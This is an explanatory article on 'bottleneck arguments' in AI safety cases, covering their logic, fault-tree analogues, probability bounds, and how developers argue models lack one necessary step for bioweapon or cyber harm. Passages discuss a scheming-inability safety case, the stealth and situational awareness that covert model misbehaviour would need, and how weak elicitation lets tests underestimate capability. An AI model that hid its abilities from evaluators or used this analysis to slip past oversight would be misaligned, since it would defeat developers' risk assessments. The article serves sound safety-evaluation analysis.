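# Bottleneck arguments: when one missing step is said to keep an AI model from a dangerous capability

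## What is a bottleneck argument?

A bottleneck argument is an argument that something will not happen because one necessary step will not happen. AI developers and the outside researchers who check their work use such arguments to explain why a model with a lot of dangerous knowledge is still unlikely to cause a disaster. For instance, the model may answer hard questions about viruses, but a person still has to do the laboratory work.

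The same reasoning turns up in ordinary life. A family buys a piano for their third-floor flat, clears a space for it and books a tuner for Saturday. But the piano weighs 200 kilograms and nobody in the family can get it up the stairs, so it won't be in the flat on Saturday. A more skilled tuner wouldn't change that, but a removal firm or a crane at the living-room window would get it there.

### The premises

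Let S stand for the step in question. The argument then runs:

1. These are the routes to the harm, a route being a set of steps that together suffice to bring it about.
2. Every one of these routes contains S.
3. Nobody and nothing will perform S.
4. So the harm will not follow.

Line 4 follows from lines 1 to 3, so all the disagreement is about whether the premises are true. Lines 1 and 2 together imply that no route avoids S. This is the necessity premise, and a list of the known routes is not enough to establish it, because it also covers routes nobody has thought of. Line 3 is the inability premise. Developers rarely state it this broadly. They usually claim only that the model, or the model with some assumed help, will not perform S. That narrower claim leaves room for substitution, in which someone else performs the step, as the removal firm would, or a different step replaces it,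 as the crane would.

OpenAI made a complete bottleneck argument in one sentence of its *o1 system card*, the safety report released with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. The company wrote that its models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because this "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". The necessity premise is in "requires" and the inability premise is in "cannot replace". But OpenAI later said, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, that it expected its coming models to be capable of giving novices "meaningful assistance".

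The word "non-experts" also matters, because a step that stops a novice may be routine for a well-equipped laboratory. A bottleneck therefore holds for a particular threat actor, which is risk analysts' term for the person or group they assume is seeking the harm, with a given amount of skill, money and time. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno pictures the harm as lying beyond a gate that the actor reaches by ladder. An expert or a state programme starts with many rungs in place and a novice with few, and the model supplies some of the missing ones.

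A model's uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they already have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) also defines harmful uplift as a marginal increase over what conventional tools already allow. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found in a minute may look alarming but give almost no uplift.

### How the single step enters a safety case

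Bottleneck arguments belong to the broader practice of making safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where people will use it. Such cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. The developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

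*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might make in a safety case into four kinds, using the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), because the head of a security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference), or because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability). In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is not capable enough to cause the harm, even without safeguards.

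Their standard form for it, published in March 2024, has six parts:

- A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists strategies by which users or the AI systems themselves could cause the harm if the developer lifted every restriction.
- The team designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a system which cannot do the tasks cannot carry out the strategies either.
- The system fails the tasks even after developers have trained it specifically to pass them.
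- That extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
- The system will go on failing throughout its period of use, although it may learn and users may modify it.
- The red team is "sufficiently competitive" with real users, and with the AI systems, at thinking up strategies.

Clymer and colleagues expected the claim about the red team's competitiveness to be difficult to justify, since any red team will miss some strategies.

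An inability argument does not have to rest on a single step. A red team with forty strategies could design a proxy task for each. But if all forty strategies share a step, one task that tests that step can replace the forty, and the inability argument becomes a bottleneck argument. One of the paper's examples is close to this. It concerns AI systems that might support and copy themselves on the internet until they had amassed a lot of money. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A system that cannot do this seems unlikely to earn enough online to support itself, unless somebody opens the account for it.

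In November 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI to turn this form of argument into a template for one domain, cyberattacks. The institute said in its announcement, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, that evaluators make an inability argument implicitly whenever they cite capability tests to show that a system is safe. The template was meant to make that argument explicit. Once it is written down, people can see where they disagree about it and how it might fail for later systems.

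*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a template that starts from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides that claim into risk models, each a combination of threat actor, type of attack and target. One example is a data analyst with little knowledge of security, at most $1,000 and several weeks to spare, who uses the AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then picks proxy tasks for each risk model, in this case one set of hacking puzzles about finding flaws and another about exploiting them. Testers use these tasks to measure whether the system could raise the analyst to the level of a more skilled attacker.

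Goemans and colleagues use two shortcuts to keep the work manageable. The first is to ask developers to examine at least the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This relies on an assumption about difficulty and doesn't require the attacks to share a step. The second shortcut is a small bottleneck argument, in which a poor score on either set of puzzles is enough to rule out the risk model. This makes sense only if the attacker has to both find a flaw and exploit it, so the template counts the puzzles as good proxies if they resemble "necessary steps" in the attack.

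Google DeepMind used the same kind of argument in a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which outside reviewers examined in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind argued that to cause severe damage by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, roughly a working knowledge of its own circumstances. It argued that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Because lacking any one required ability is enough, each ability added to the list gives the developer another chance to make its case, which is a good reason to examine why each one is included.

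### The appeal and the cost

Some simple arithmetic explains much of the appeal. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model certain cyberattacks as chains in which every phase must succeed. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances for its phases, where each chance assumes that the earlier phases have gone well:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

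Suppose that an attack has five phases, all of which must succeed. Four of them succeed nine times in ten, and the fifth succeeds once in a hundred. The whole attack then succeeds about 0.7% of the time. If a better model makes the other four phases certain to succeed, that figure rises only to 1%. A tester who is sure of the weak phase's success rate, and that no attacker can bypass that phase, can ignore the other four.

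Testing one skill is also cheaper than testing an attack. AI developers call such tests "bottleneck assessments", a term used in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Developers can instead compare a new model's scores with those of an older model they already consider safe, but this becomes less informative as new models become more capable. They can also have novices act out a large part of an attack, with and without the model. This requires no assumption about bottlenecks, but it is expensive and runs into legal and safety limits. If a bottleneck assessment shows that the model lacks the crucial skill, the developer can conclude that the risk would be low even if the model were widely shared.

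A developer who relies on an inability argument alone may have no safeguards in place when a premise fails, because the argument is a reason to do without them. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the company's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, describes what depended on the sentence about laboratory skills in the case of o1-preview. A risk rating of "medium" committed OpenAI to no special precautions. A rating of "high", for a model that could meaningfully help novices, would have barred release until the company had added safeguards and brought the risk back down.

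For comparison, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the DeepMind case to rely mainly on control. The paper lists the case's defeaters, which are ways a claim could be false despite the evidence for it. Many of them "would be fatal for an inability argument alone" but do less damage when the case relies heavily on oversight and other safeguards. One open defeater, which the paper rates as high, is that tools, memory and surrounding software might give a model stealth that it lacked when tested.

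That worry is about elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance in a test. Failure on a task is weaker evidence than success, because it may show only that the testers went about it badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the lack of any reliable upper bound on capabilities as one of the fundamental limits of current testing. Tests can underestimate a model by a wide margin. According to the critique of OpenAI's tests, a Google security team gave GPT-4 Turbo an elaborate set of debugging tools several months after its release and raised its scores on a cyberattack benchmark from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task.

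Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers leave a margin of safety by showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task. The AI Security Institute accepts the corollary that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold. A bottleneck can also erode, which means that it weakens without any change in the model because the missing step becomes easier, cheaper or avoidable. The Frontier Model Forum mentions tools that appear after the test, and attackers who combine two models so that each makes up for the other's weakness.

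Developers also use the word "bottleneck" without making this kind of argument. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) uses it for the critical steps where the company places safeguards, without presuming that those steps would remain obstacles on their own.

### Who cannot perform the step?

"S is out of reach" can mean three different things:

- The model alone cannot perform S.
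- The model and its user cannot perform S.
- The model, its user, and anyone or anything they can hire, buy or build cannot perform S.

A bottleneck argument says that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability because it can't do one necessary step. The argument can fail if someone could hire others to do that step. For example, a family that can't lift a piano, even with a handbook on moving one, may still get it upstairs if they can phone movers and pay them.

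Automated tests, in which the model works through tasks with no human involved, measure only what the model can do alone and can be a poor guide to what a person could do with it. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that novices answering long-form biology questions scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with help from its model GPT-4o. A month later it reported that GPT-4o, apparently working by itself, scored about 0%. That score did not show that a person using the model would also do badly. The true gap could be smaller than these figures suggest, because OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring in between, according to the critique of its tests that compares them.

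Trials that compare people working with and without a model give evidence about what the model and its user can do together. But participants cannot pay a contractor or bring in a friend who has done the job before unless the trial's rules allow it.

The claim about everything the model and its user could hire, buy or build depends mostly on facts outside the test: which services are for sale, to whom and at what price, and what machines can do. No test score can settle it. The claim also needs a limit, because with unlimited money and time hardly any step stays out of reach. This limit is called the resource budget, meaning the money, computing, time and help that the analyst assumes the model or its user has. Goemans and colleagues include parts of this budget in their template. They want testers to assume the tools, computing and internet access that users would realistically have, and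 they assign a sum to each threat actor, from $1,000 for a novice to as much as $1 billion for a well-resourced state.

Only this broadest claim supports a conclusion about harm in the world, because the harm follows if S gets done, no matter who does it. Someone who shows that the model fails at S and concludes that the harm will not happen has assumed, without saying so, that nobody else will do S.

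The two steps that come up most often are hands-on laboratory work and large-scale computing. Part of the barrier in laboratory work is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually learn by practice or from a teacher. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) names specialised knowledge and laboratory skills as historical barriers to weapons development, and warns that AI may spread some of them more widely. An actor might need large-scale computing, for example, to train a biological AI model, which learns from data such as genomes or protein structures rather than text. A threat actor would look for substitutes for the two in different places, because computing can be rented by the hour while tacit knowledge is held by people.

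## What must be true for one step to block every route?

One step can block every route to a harm only if it belongs to every set of steps that would cause the harm, or in mathematical terms, to the intersection of those sets.

Suppose that analysts know of three routes to some harm and label the steps with letters:

- R₁ = {a, c, s, d}
- R₂ = {b, s, d}
- R₃ = {b, s, e}

Step d is on R₁ and R₂, but someone who takes R₃ can skip it. Step b is on R₂ and R₃ but not on R₁. Only s is on all three, so R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃ = {s}. If nobody performs s, none of these routes leads to the harm, however easy the other steps become.

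Then somebody finds a fourth route, R₄ = {b, f, e}, which replaces s on R₃ with f. The intersection is now empty, so there is no longer a bottleneck, even though the model hasn't changed and s is as hard as before.

A new route can remove steps from the set that all routes share, but it can't add any. A single route without s therefore proves that s isn't necessary, while even a hundred more routes that contain s wouldn't prove that it is.

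A developer could still make an inability argument after the discovery of R₄, but it would have to cover two steps, so a test of s alone is no longer enough. If nobody performs either s or f, all four routes fail. The same is true of s and b, and of s and e.

The steps on a route also depend on the threat actor. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a software developer who attacks the critical infrastructure where they work. The developer already knows something about the target and would probably act from inside its network, so the outside research that an outsider would have to do first is not a critical capability for this attacker.

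### The same idea in fault trees

Engineers have worked with sets like these since the 1960s. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event, such as an engine failure, back to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a standard text written for NASA, defines two kinds of set that are useful here.

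A cut set is a group of basic events that cause the unwanted event if they all occur. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave a group that is no longer enough to cause the unwanted event. A route in a bottleneck argument is a minimal cut set in which the events are an attacker's successes instead of a machine's failures. Superfluous steps have to be removed before looking for the steps that all routes share. If every known attacker had kept a diary, keeping a diary would be common to all their attacks, but it would not be a bottleneck, because the attacks could have succeeded without it.

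A path set is a group of events whose absence guarantees that the unwanted event will not occur. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest "minimal prevention sets" as a more descriptive name for minimal path sets. A bottleneck is a minimal path set with one member. In the example above, {s} is a bottleneck until R₄ is found. After that, every minimal path set is a pair, such as {s, f}.

A path set with one member is a single event whose prevention is enough to prevent the failure, whereas a cut set with one member is a single event that causes the failure by itself. In one of the handbook's small examples, component D fails if A fails and either B or C also fails. The minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, and the minimal path sets are {A} and {B, C}. Because {A} is a path set, keeping A working is enough to protect D. A's failure is necessary for D's failure but not sufficient.

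A path set's guarantee covers only the routes included in the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive", because analysts include only the ones they consider realistic. This is less of a problem for a fuel valve, which has a limited number of parts, all shown in a drawing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can largely identify in advance how a system might fail. They consider this assumption a poor fit for AI systems, which have general-purpose abilities and work in open-ended environments.

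### What doubt about necessity does to the numbers

Few people would claim to be certain that a step is necessary, so it helps to see what a little doubt does to the conclusion. Let H be the harm, and let S now stand for the event that someone performs the step. The harm comes about either with S or without it:

P(H) = P(H and S) + P(H and not S)

The chance that H and S both happen cannot be greater than the chance that S happens. Therefore:

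P(H) ≤ P(S) + P(H and not S)

P(S) reflects doubt about the inability premise, and P(H and not S) reflects doubt about the necessity premise. If S is necessary, the harm cannot happen without it, so P(H and not S) is zero.

Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that someone performs the step, a 5% chance that an unlisted route avoids it, and a 20% chance that somebody succeeds by that route if it exists. The chance of harm without the step is then 5% × 20% = 1%, so the total chance of harm is at most 1% + 1% = 2%.

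Now suppose a much better test justifies lowering the chance that someone performs the step from 1% to 0.1%. The limit falls only to 1.1%, and even a perfect test could not bring it below 1%, because there would still be a 1% chance that the step isn't necessary.

| What the developer improves | Chance that someone performs the step | Chance of harm without the step | Upper limit on the chance of harm |
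|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Test of the step, tenfold | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Doubt about unlisted routes, halved | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

These numbers are invented, and the limit is cautious because it counts every performance of the step as a catastrophe. But they do show that once the test is good, the developer gains more by looking for other routes than by testing the same step again.

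The reasoning is a special case of a point that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made about all estimates of very small risks. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance on the assumption that its argument is sound. If A stands for "the argument is sound" and X for the catastrophe, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

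Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Arguments may be flawed more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

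The formula also applies when a bottleneck argument concludes, as such arguments often do, that something is "completely impossible". This claim means that P(X | A) is zero, but P(X) can still be above zero because the argument may be wrong.

When an argument gives an estimate close to zero, doubt about the argument in practice raises the estimate, because it has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues recommend adding a second, independent argument, because the chance that both are flawed is smaller than the chance that one is. Two bottleneck arguments that name different steps but rely on the same list of routes are not independent, because a route missing from the list might avoid both steps.

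### Three common errors

One error is to infer "one hard step lies on every route" from "every route has a hard step". In the example with four routes, s and f might both be very hard. Every route would then contain a hard step (s on R₁, R₂ and R₃, and f on R₄), but no hard step would be on all four. Showing that a model cannot perform s would therefore not show whether it can complete R₄.

Suppose twenty routes each have their own hard step, with a 1% chance of being overcome. If these chances are independent and everything else on the routes is easy, the chance that at least one route opens is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If all twenty routes shared a single hard step with the same odds, the chance would be 1%.

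Meta's safety framework comes close to this error. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company as writing that its threat scenarios describe "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway" to a catastrophe. A part that is essential to one pathway may be absent from another. The reviewers gave Meta 50% for how precisely it had defined its method, and suggested that it identify the steps of each pathway, for instance with fault trees. These would also show which steps the pathways share.

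Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to concentrate on capabilities that make a critical difference to an attacker, and they list bottlenecks separately from the most challenging parts of the work. The hardest step on the usual route may not be a bottleneck, because an attacker may be able to avoid it.

People also mistake steps that require a lot of resources for impossible ones. Whether a step is out of reach depends on the resources available and how many people might try it. If a thousand people each have an independent one in ten thousand chance of completing such a step, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10%.

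The error that is easiest to miss is a change in the description of the step partway through the argument. "Laboratory work" can stand for at least two different things:

| Description of the step | Is it on every route? | Is it out of reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone does laboratory work | Yes, if the harm requires a physical product made in a laboratory | No, trained people do it every day |
| The model handles the equipment | No, a person can do it | Yes, for a model that only produces text |

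Neither row describes a bottleneck, because a bottleneck needs a "yes" in both columns. An argument might take its claim of necessity from "someone does laboratory work" and its claim of inability from "the model handles the equipment". It may sound convincing, but only because the two descriptions share a name.

OpenAI's sentence about laboratory skills in the *o1 system card* can be read as making this error. It avoids the error if it means that a novice with the model's help still cannot do the laboratory work.

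A broad description of the step, such as "someone does laboratory work", probably covers every route, but it is difficult to show that nobody will do that work. If the description is narrow, such as "the model does it unaided", it is easier to show that the model can't do the step but harder to show that every route requires it. The argument supports its conclusion only if the step is both necessary and missing under the same description.

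### Grounds for thinking a step is necessary

People say "there is no other way" for reasons of very different strength.

The strongest basis for claiming that one step blocks every route is physical law. No machine can run without a source of energy, including machines that haven't been invented yet. An argument from physical law covers every route, so it doesn't depend on listing them.

A step may also be necessary only with present technology. Photography needed light-sensitive chemicals until engineers built electronic sensors. Before then, every camera on sale needed them, but that did not mean every future camera would.

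The fact that people usually take a step is even weaker evidence that the step is necessary. Most people who sell a house use an estate agent, so someone who studied only ordinary sales might wrongly conclude that an agent was required. Past attacks can mislead analysts in the same way, because they show only the routes attackers chose, and other routes may have been open to them.

Finally, someone may believe a step is necessary only because they haven't thought of another way. The family with the piano might agree that it has to come up the stairs until a neighbour suggests the window. This can feel the same as being constrained by a law of nature, since no alternative comes to mind in either case. One way to tell them apart is to ask why a route without the step would fail. Someone relying on a physical law can give a reason that covers every such route, whereas someone who has missed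 an alternative can only go through the routes they know.

The need for fissile material in nuclear weapons is about as strong a case as there is. A nuclear explosion depends on a chain reaction, in which atomic nuclei split and release particles that split more nuclei. Few materials can sustain such a reaction, and a weapon needs a minimum amount of one of them. This requirement follows from physics, so it also applies to fission weapons that nobody has designed yet. Even if an AI model explained the physics perfectly, its user would still lack the material.

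The material is also hard to get. Making it normally takes large industrial plants, which few countries have, and governments guard their stocks. Inspectors can weigh it and check the amount against the records. They have no such check when the barrier is knowledge or skill, because people keep a skill after teaching it to others, and nobody can count how many have learned it.

For nuclear weapons, the necessary step is to obtain fissile material, not to produce it, because a group might steal it or receive it from a state. Physics makes this step necessary only for weapons that rely on fission. Thermonuclear weapons get much of their energy from fusion but use a fission explosion to set it off. No country is known to have built one that works without that explosion, but this is a fact about technology so far rather than about physics.

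A missing step also rules out only the harms that require it. A nuclear explosion requires fissile material, but a group that wants to kill a large number of people may have other means. Defining a harm narrowly makes it easier to show that a step is necessary, but it also makes the conclusion less reassuring. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, concerns damage that a model causes by *covertly* pursuing its own aims, so some degree of stealth is necessary almost by definition. It could not rule out damage that a model causes openly.

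The steps that developers usually name for AI have weaker support than this. Physics requires that someone or something handle the materials in a laboratory, but not that it be a person with years of training. No known law sets how much computing most useful tasks take, so someone may always find a more efficient method. Claims about skill and computing therefore rest mostly on present technology, and they need evidence about what people can do now and how quickly that is changing.

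### Looking for the missing routes

When no physical law determines whether every route requires the step, developers have to search for routes that avoid it. They can use a red team or probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods in which analysts trace how accidents or attacks could happen and estimate how likely and severe they are. The nuclear and aerospace industries have used such methods for decades.

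Analysts can use a fault tree to work backwards from a harm to its possible causes, or an event tree to work forwards from an initial event to its possible consequences. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that finding a full set of accident sequences generally requires both. Working backwards keeps the analysis on the harm in question, and working forwards helps make it broad enough.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, developed a version of these methods for AI systems. They consider it impossible to list every way in which AI could cause harm, so they give assessors a structured way to sample the possibilities. They sort the relevant features, which they call aspects, into four categories:

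- capabilities, or what the system can do
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in cybersecurity
- affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act
- impact domains, the parts of society or nature where harm would occur

One of their techniques, bottleneck analysis, examines each aspect in turn. An assessor holds the other aspects fixed, imagines this one at the highest level plausible for the system, and asks what harm becomes possible. For society's shared ability to work out what is true, for example, the assessor considers whether a moderate decline would let existing AI systems do much more damage.

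This is nearly the reverse of a bottleneck argument, which infers from a weak ability that there will be no harm, but it can help to test one. Suppose a developer argues that a model cannot break into a company's network because it cannot find software flaws. An assessor could assume that this skill stays at its present level and imagine the model at its most persuasive. If the model could then talk an employee into handing over a password, finding software flaws is not a necessary step.

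Raising one aspect at a time will miss routes that open only when two aspects improve together. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore add a separate analysis of how aspects interact. They also accept that their method examines each route in somewhat less depth so that it can cover more routes.

A search of this kind can make it less likely that the list is missing a route, but it can't prove that the list is complete. How much it reduces that likelihood depends on how good the searchers are.

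In the earlier example, the chance of an unlisted route was 5%. If a red team with a 60% chance of finding such a route, if one exists, searches and finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to (0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95), or about 2%. With the other numbers unchanged, the upper limit on the chance of harm falls from 2% to about 1.4%. A second search by people with the same training and assumptions would probably lower the limit by much less, since they would tend to overlook the same things.

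The 60% is a guess, and developers rarely have good evidence for such a figure. They could make a rough estimate by having two teams list routes separately and comparing the lists. If the lists overlap little, there are probably many routes that neither team has found.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reach a similar conclusion about AI risk models in general. Analysts can cover only a small part of the possible scenarios and have no objective test of when they have covered enough, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is enough for comparing defences or finding the most important routes, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound.

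If nineteen out of twenty routes to the harm pass through step s, then s is an excellent place to put a safeguard. But that doesn't show the harm cannot happen, because the twentieth route avoids s.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a safety case can't replace building scenarios, because its writer sets out to support a claim, not to map every way the claim could fail. They recommend that developers build the scenarios first and use the results as evidence in the safety case.

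Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object more broadly to calling an AI system safe because its developer "cannot find issues" with it. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

Goemans and colleagues' safety case template for cyberattacks shows how developers might deal with routes they cannot foresee. It includes a separate claim that the list of risk models is comprehensive, and it divides attacks into conventional ones, which testers can list and check, and novel ones, which they may not be able to anticipate. After release, the developer would watch for novel attacks, revise the safety case when one appeared, and respond to the danger.

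Feakins and colleagues criticise this part of the template because it offers evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. The criticism is fair, because being ready to notice a new route doesn't show that there isn't one. Monitoring also helps only if the developer can still act on the results. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer cannot effectively withdraw an open-source system once people have copied it, so the safety case for such a system needs more foresight.

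## How do AI developers argue that a model cannot perform the deciding step?

A developer who relies on a bottleneck argument has to show, for each new model, that the model cannot perform the missing step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this for chemical and biological weapons several times in 2026. Its conclusion stayed the same from June to November, but the model weaknesses it cited kept changing.

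### From novices to rare experts

In May 2025 Anthropic stopped claiming that its best model could not help novices with such weapons. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, to keep it from assisting with certain weapons-related tasks. Tests in the model's *System card* included uplift trials, expert red-teaming and questions about virology. Anthropic described the decision as a precaution, because scores had risen so far that it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 could help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons, though it hadn't shown that the model could.

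Because the burden of proof is on the developer, an inability argument can fail like this without anyone showing that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic defined them in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
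- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing them. A well-resourced team with the model could then do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and the later models in this series as having crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, although it says that nobody can be fully confident they have. It therefore relies on safeguards for these weapons, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. For CB-2, it still argues that the models cannot perform the deciding step, which is to supply the knowledge and judgement of a rare expert.

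Between Opus 4 in 2025 and Mythos 5 in 2026, the argument shifted from what a novice could do with the model to what a well-funded team of scientists could do with it, and the harm in question changed too. The argument moved because this was the only case in which Anthropic could still argue that something essential was missing.

The definition of CB-2 describes scarce expertise as the "primary barrier" to novel weapons, which is weaker than claiming that every route requires it. The definition also names recruiting a specialist, an obvious substitute for using the model. A determination that a model falls short of CB-2 therefore means that the model doesn't remove the need for such a specialist, which is only weak evidence about whether somebody will develop a novel weapon.

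Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August review of all its models, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the company's policy changes. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model might help. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about examining only that path. The new wording builds the bottleneck argument's necessity premise into the threshold, so no test of the threshold can show that the premise is wrong.

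### A close decision on Mythos 5

Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It found the model too weak at coming up with new ideas and recovering from serious errors to replace most kinds of world-class expert. But Anthropic also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances, and might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

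The strongest evidence pointing towards CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless purpose. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease and three a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggests that rare expertise was not decisive. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

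With three pairs on each side, the result could easily be luck. If all six pairs were equally good, there would still be a 20% chance (3/6 × 2/5) that generalist pairs took the top two places. So the exercise doesn't show that generalists with the model do better than specialists, but it does make it harder to argue that specialists keep a large advantage.

Other trials gave Anthropic more support. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, worked on catastrophic scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. In a separate trial, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. The model gave significant uplift but could not solve some practical problems. Reviewers also complained of invented citations, overoptimistic plans and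 figures that changed from one session to the next.

Anthropic relied on restrictions as well as the model's inability. It offered the underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5, with looser restrictions, for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In the June card, Anthropic still rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. It acknowledged that a highly capable state making a determined attempt might have a significant chance of getting access to the unrestricted model, for instance by stealing it.

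### Ruling out Opus 5 by comparison

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports only automated tests of chemical and biological ability, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 must fall short of CB-2 because it was weaker than Mythos 5, which had itself fallen short.

Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on the automated tests and sometimes did slightly better, so Anthropic turned to a small experiment to support the claim that Opus 5 was weaker. A model had 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project by itself, with the goal of producing 30 designs that would attach to one protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. One attempt produced 17 unranked designs after the model had abandoned part of the goal, and the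 other produced none.

Anthropic attributed the difference to Opus 5's habit of endlessly checking its work. The model built elaborate verification procedures and then spent hours repairing them. This is a real weakness in how the model uses its time, but a person who noticed the loop might be able to stop it. The failure is therefore weak evidence that Opus 5 lacked the necessary knowledge of biology.

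The comparison also depends on the June judgement that Mythos 5 was below the threshold. If that judgement was wrong, Opus 5 could be weaker than Mythos 5 and still reach the threshold.

### Mythos 5.1 and the tests that no longer help

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again one model with two levels of safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) calls rare expert talent "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons" and concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model does not functionally replace that talent.

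Few of the automated tests supported that conclusion. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about known biological threats, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. These results are relevant to CB-1, which Anthropic had already conceded.

Two other tests are relevant to CB-2. In the first, Mythos 5.1 received measurements for a set of RNA sequences, without being told what the measurements meant, and had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new high-scoring ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology. The model's average over eight attempts was better than three-quarters of them at design and nine in ten at prediction. One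 of its prediction attempts beat the best human score. In the second test, it had to predict which of 1,000 altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Using reasoning alone, it outperformed a simple application of a specialised biological AI model.

Anthropic describes success on each of these tests as a necessary but insufficient sign of the ability to design novel biology. Such a test supports the argument that a model lacks this ability only while the model fails it. Once the model passes, the developer has to find another necessary skill that the model still lacks.

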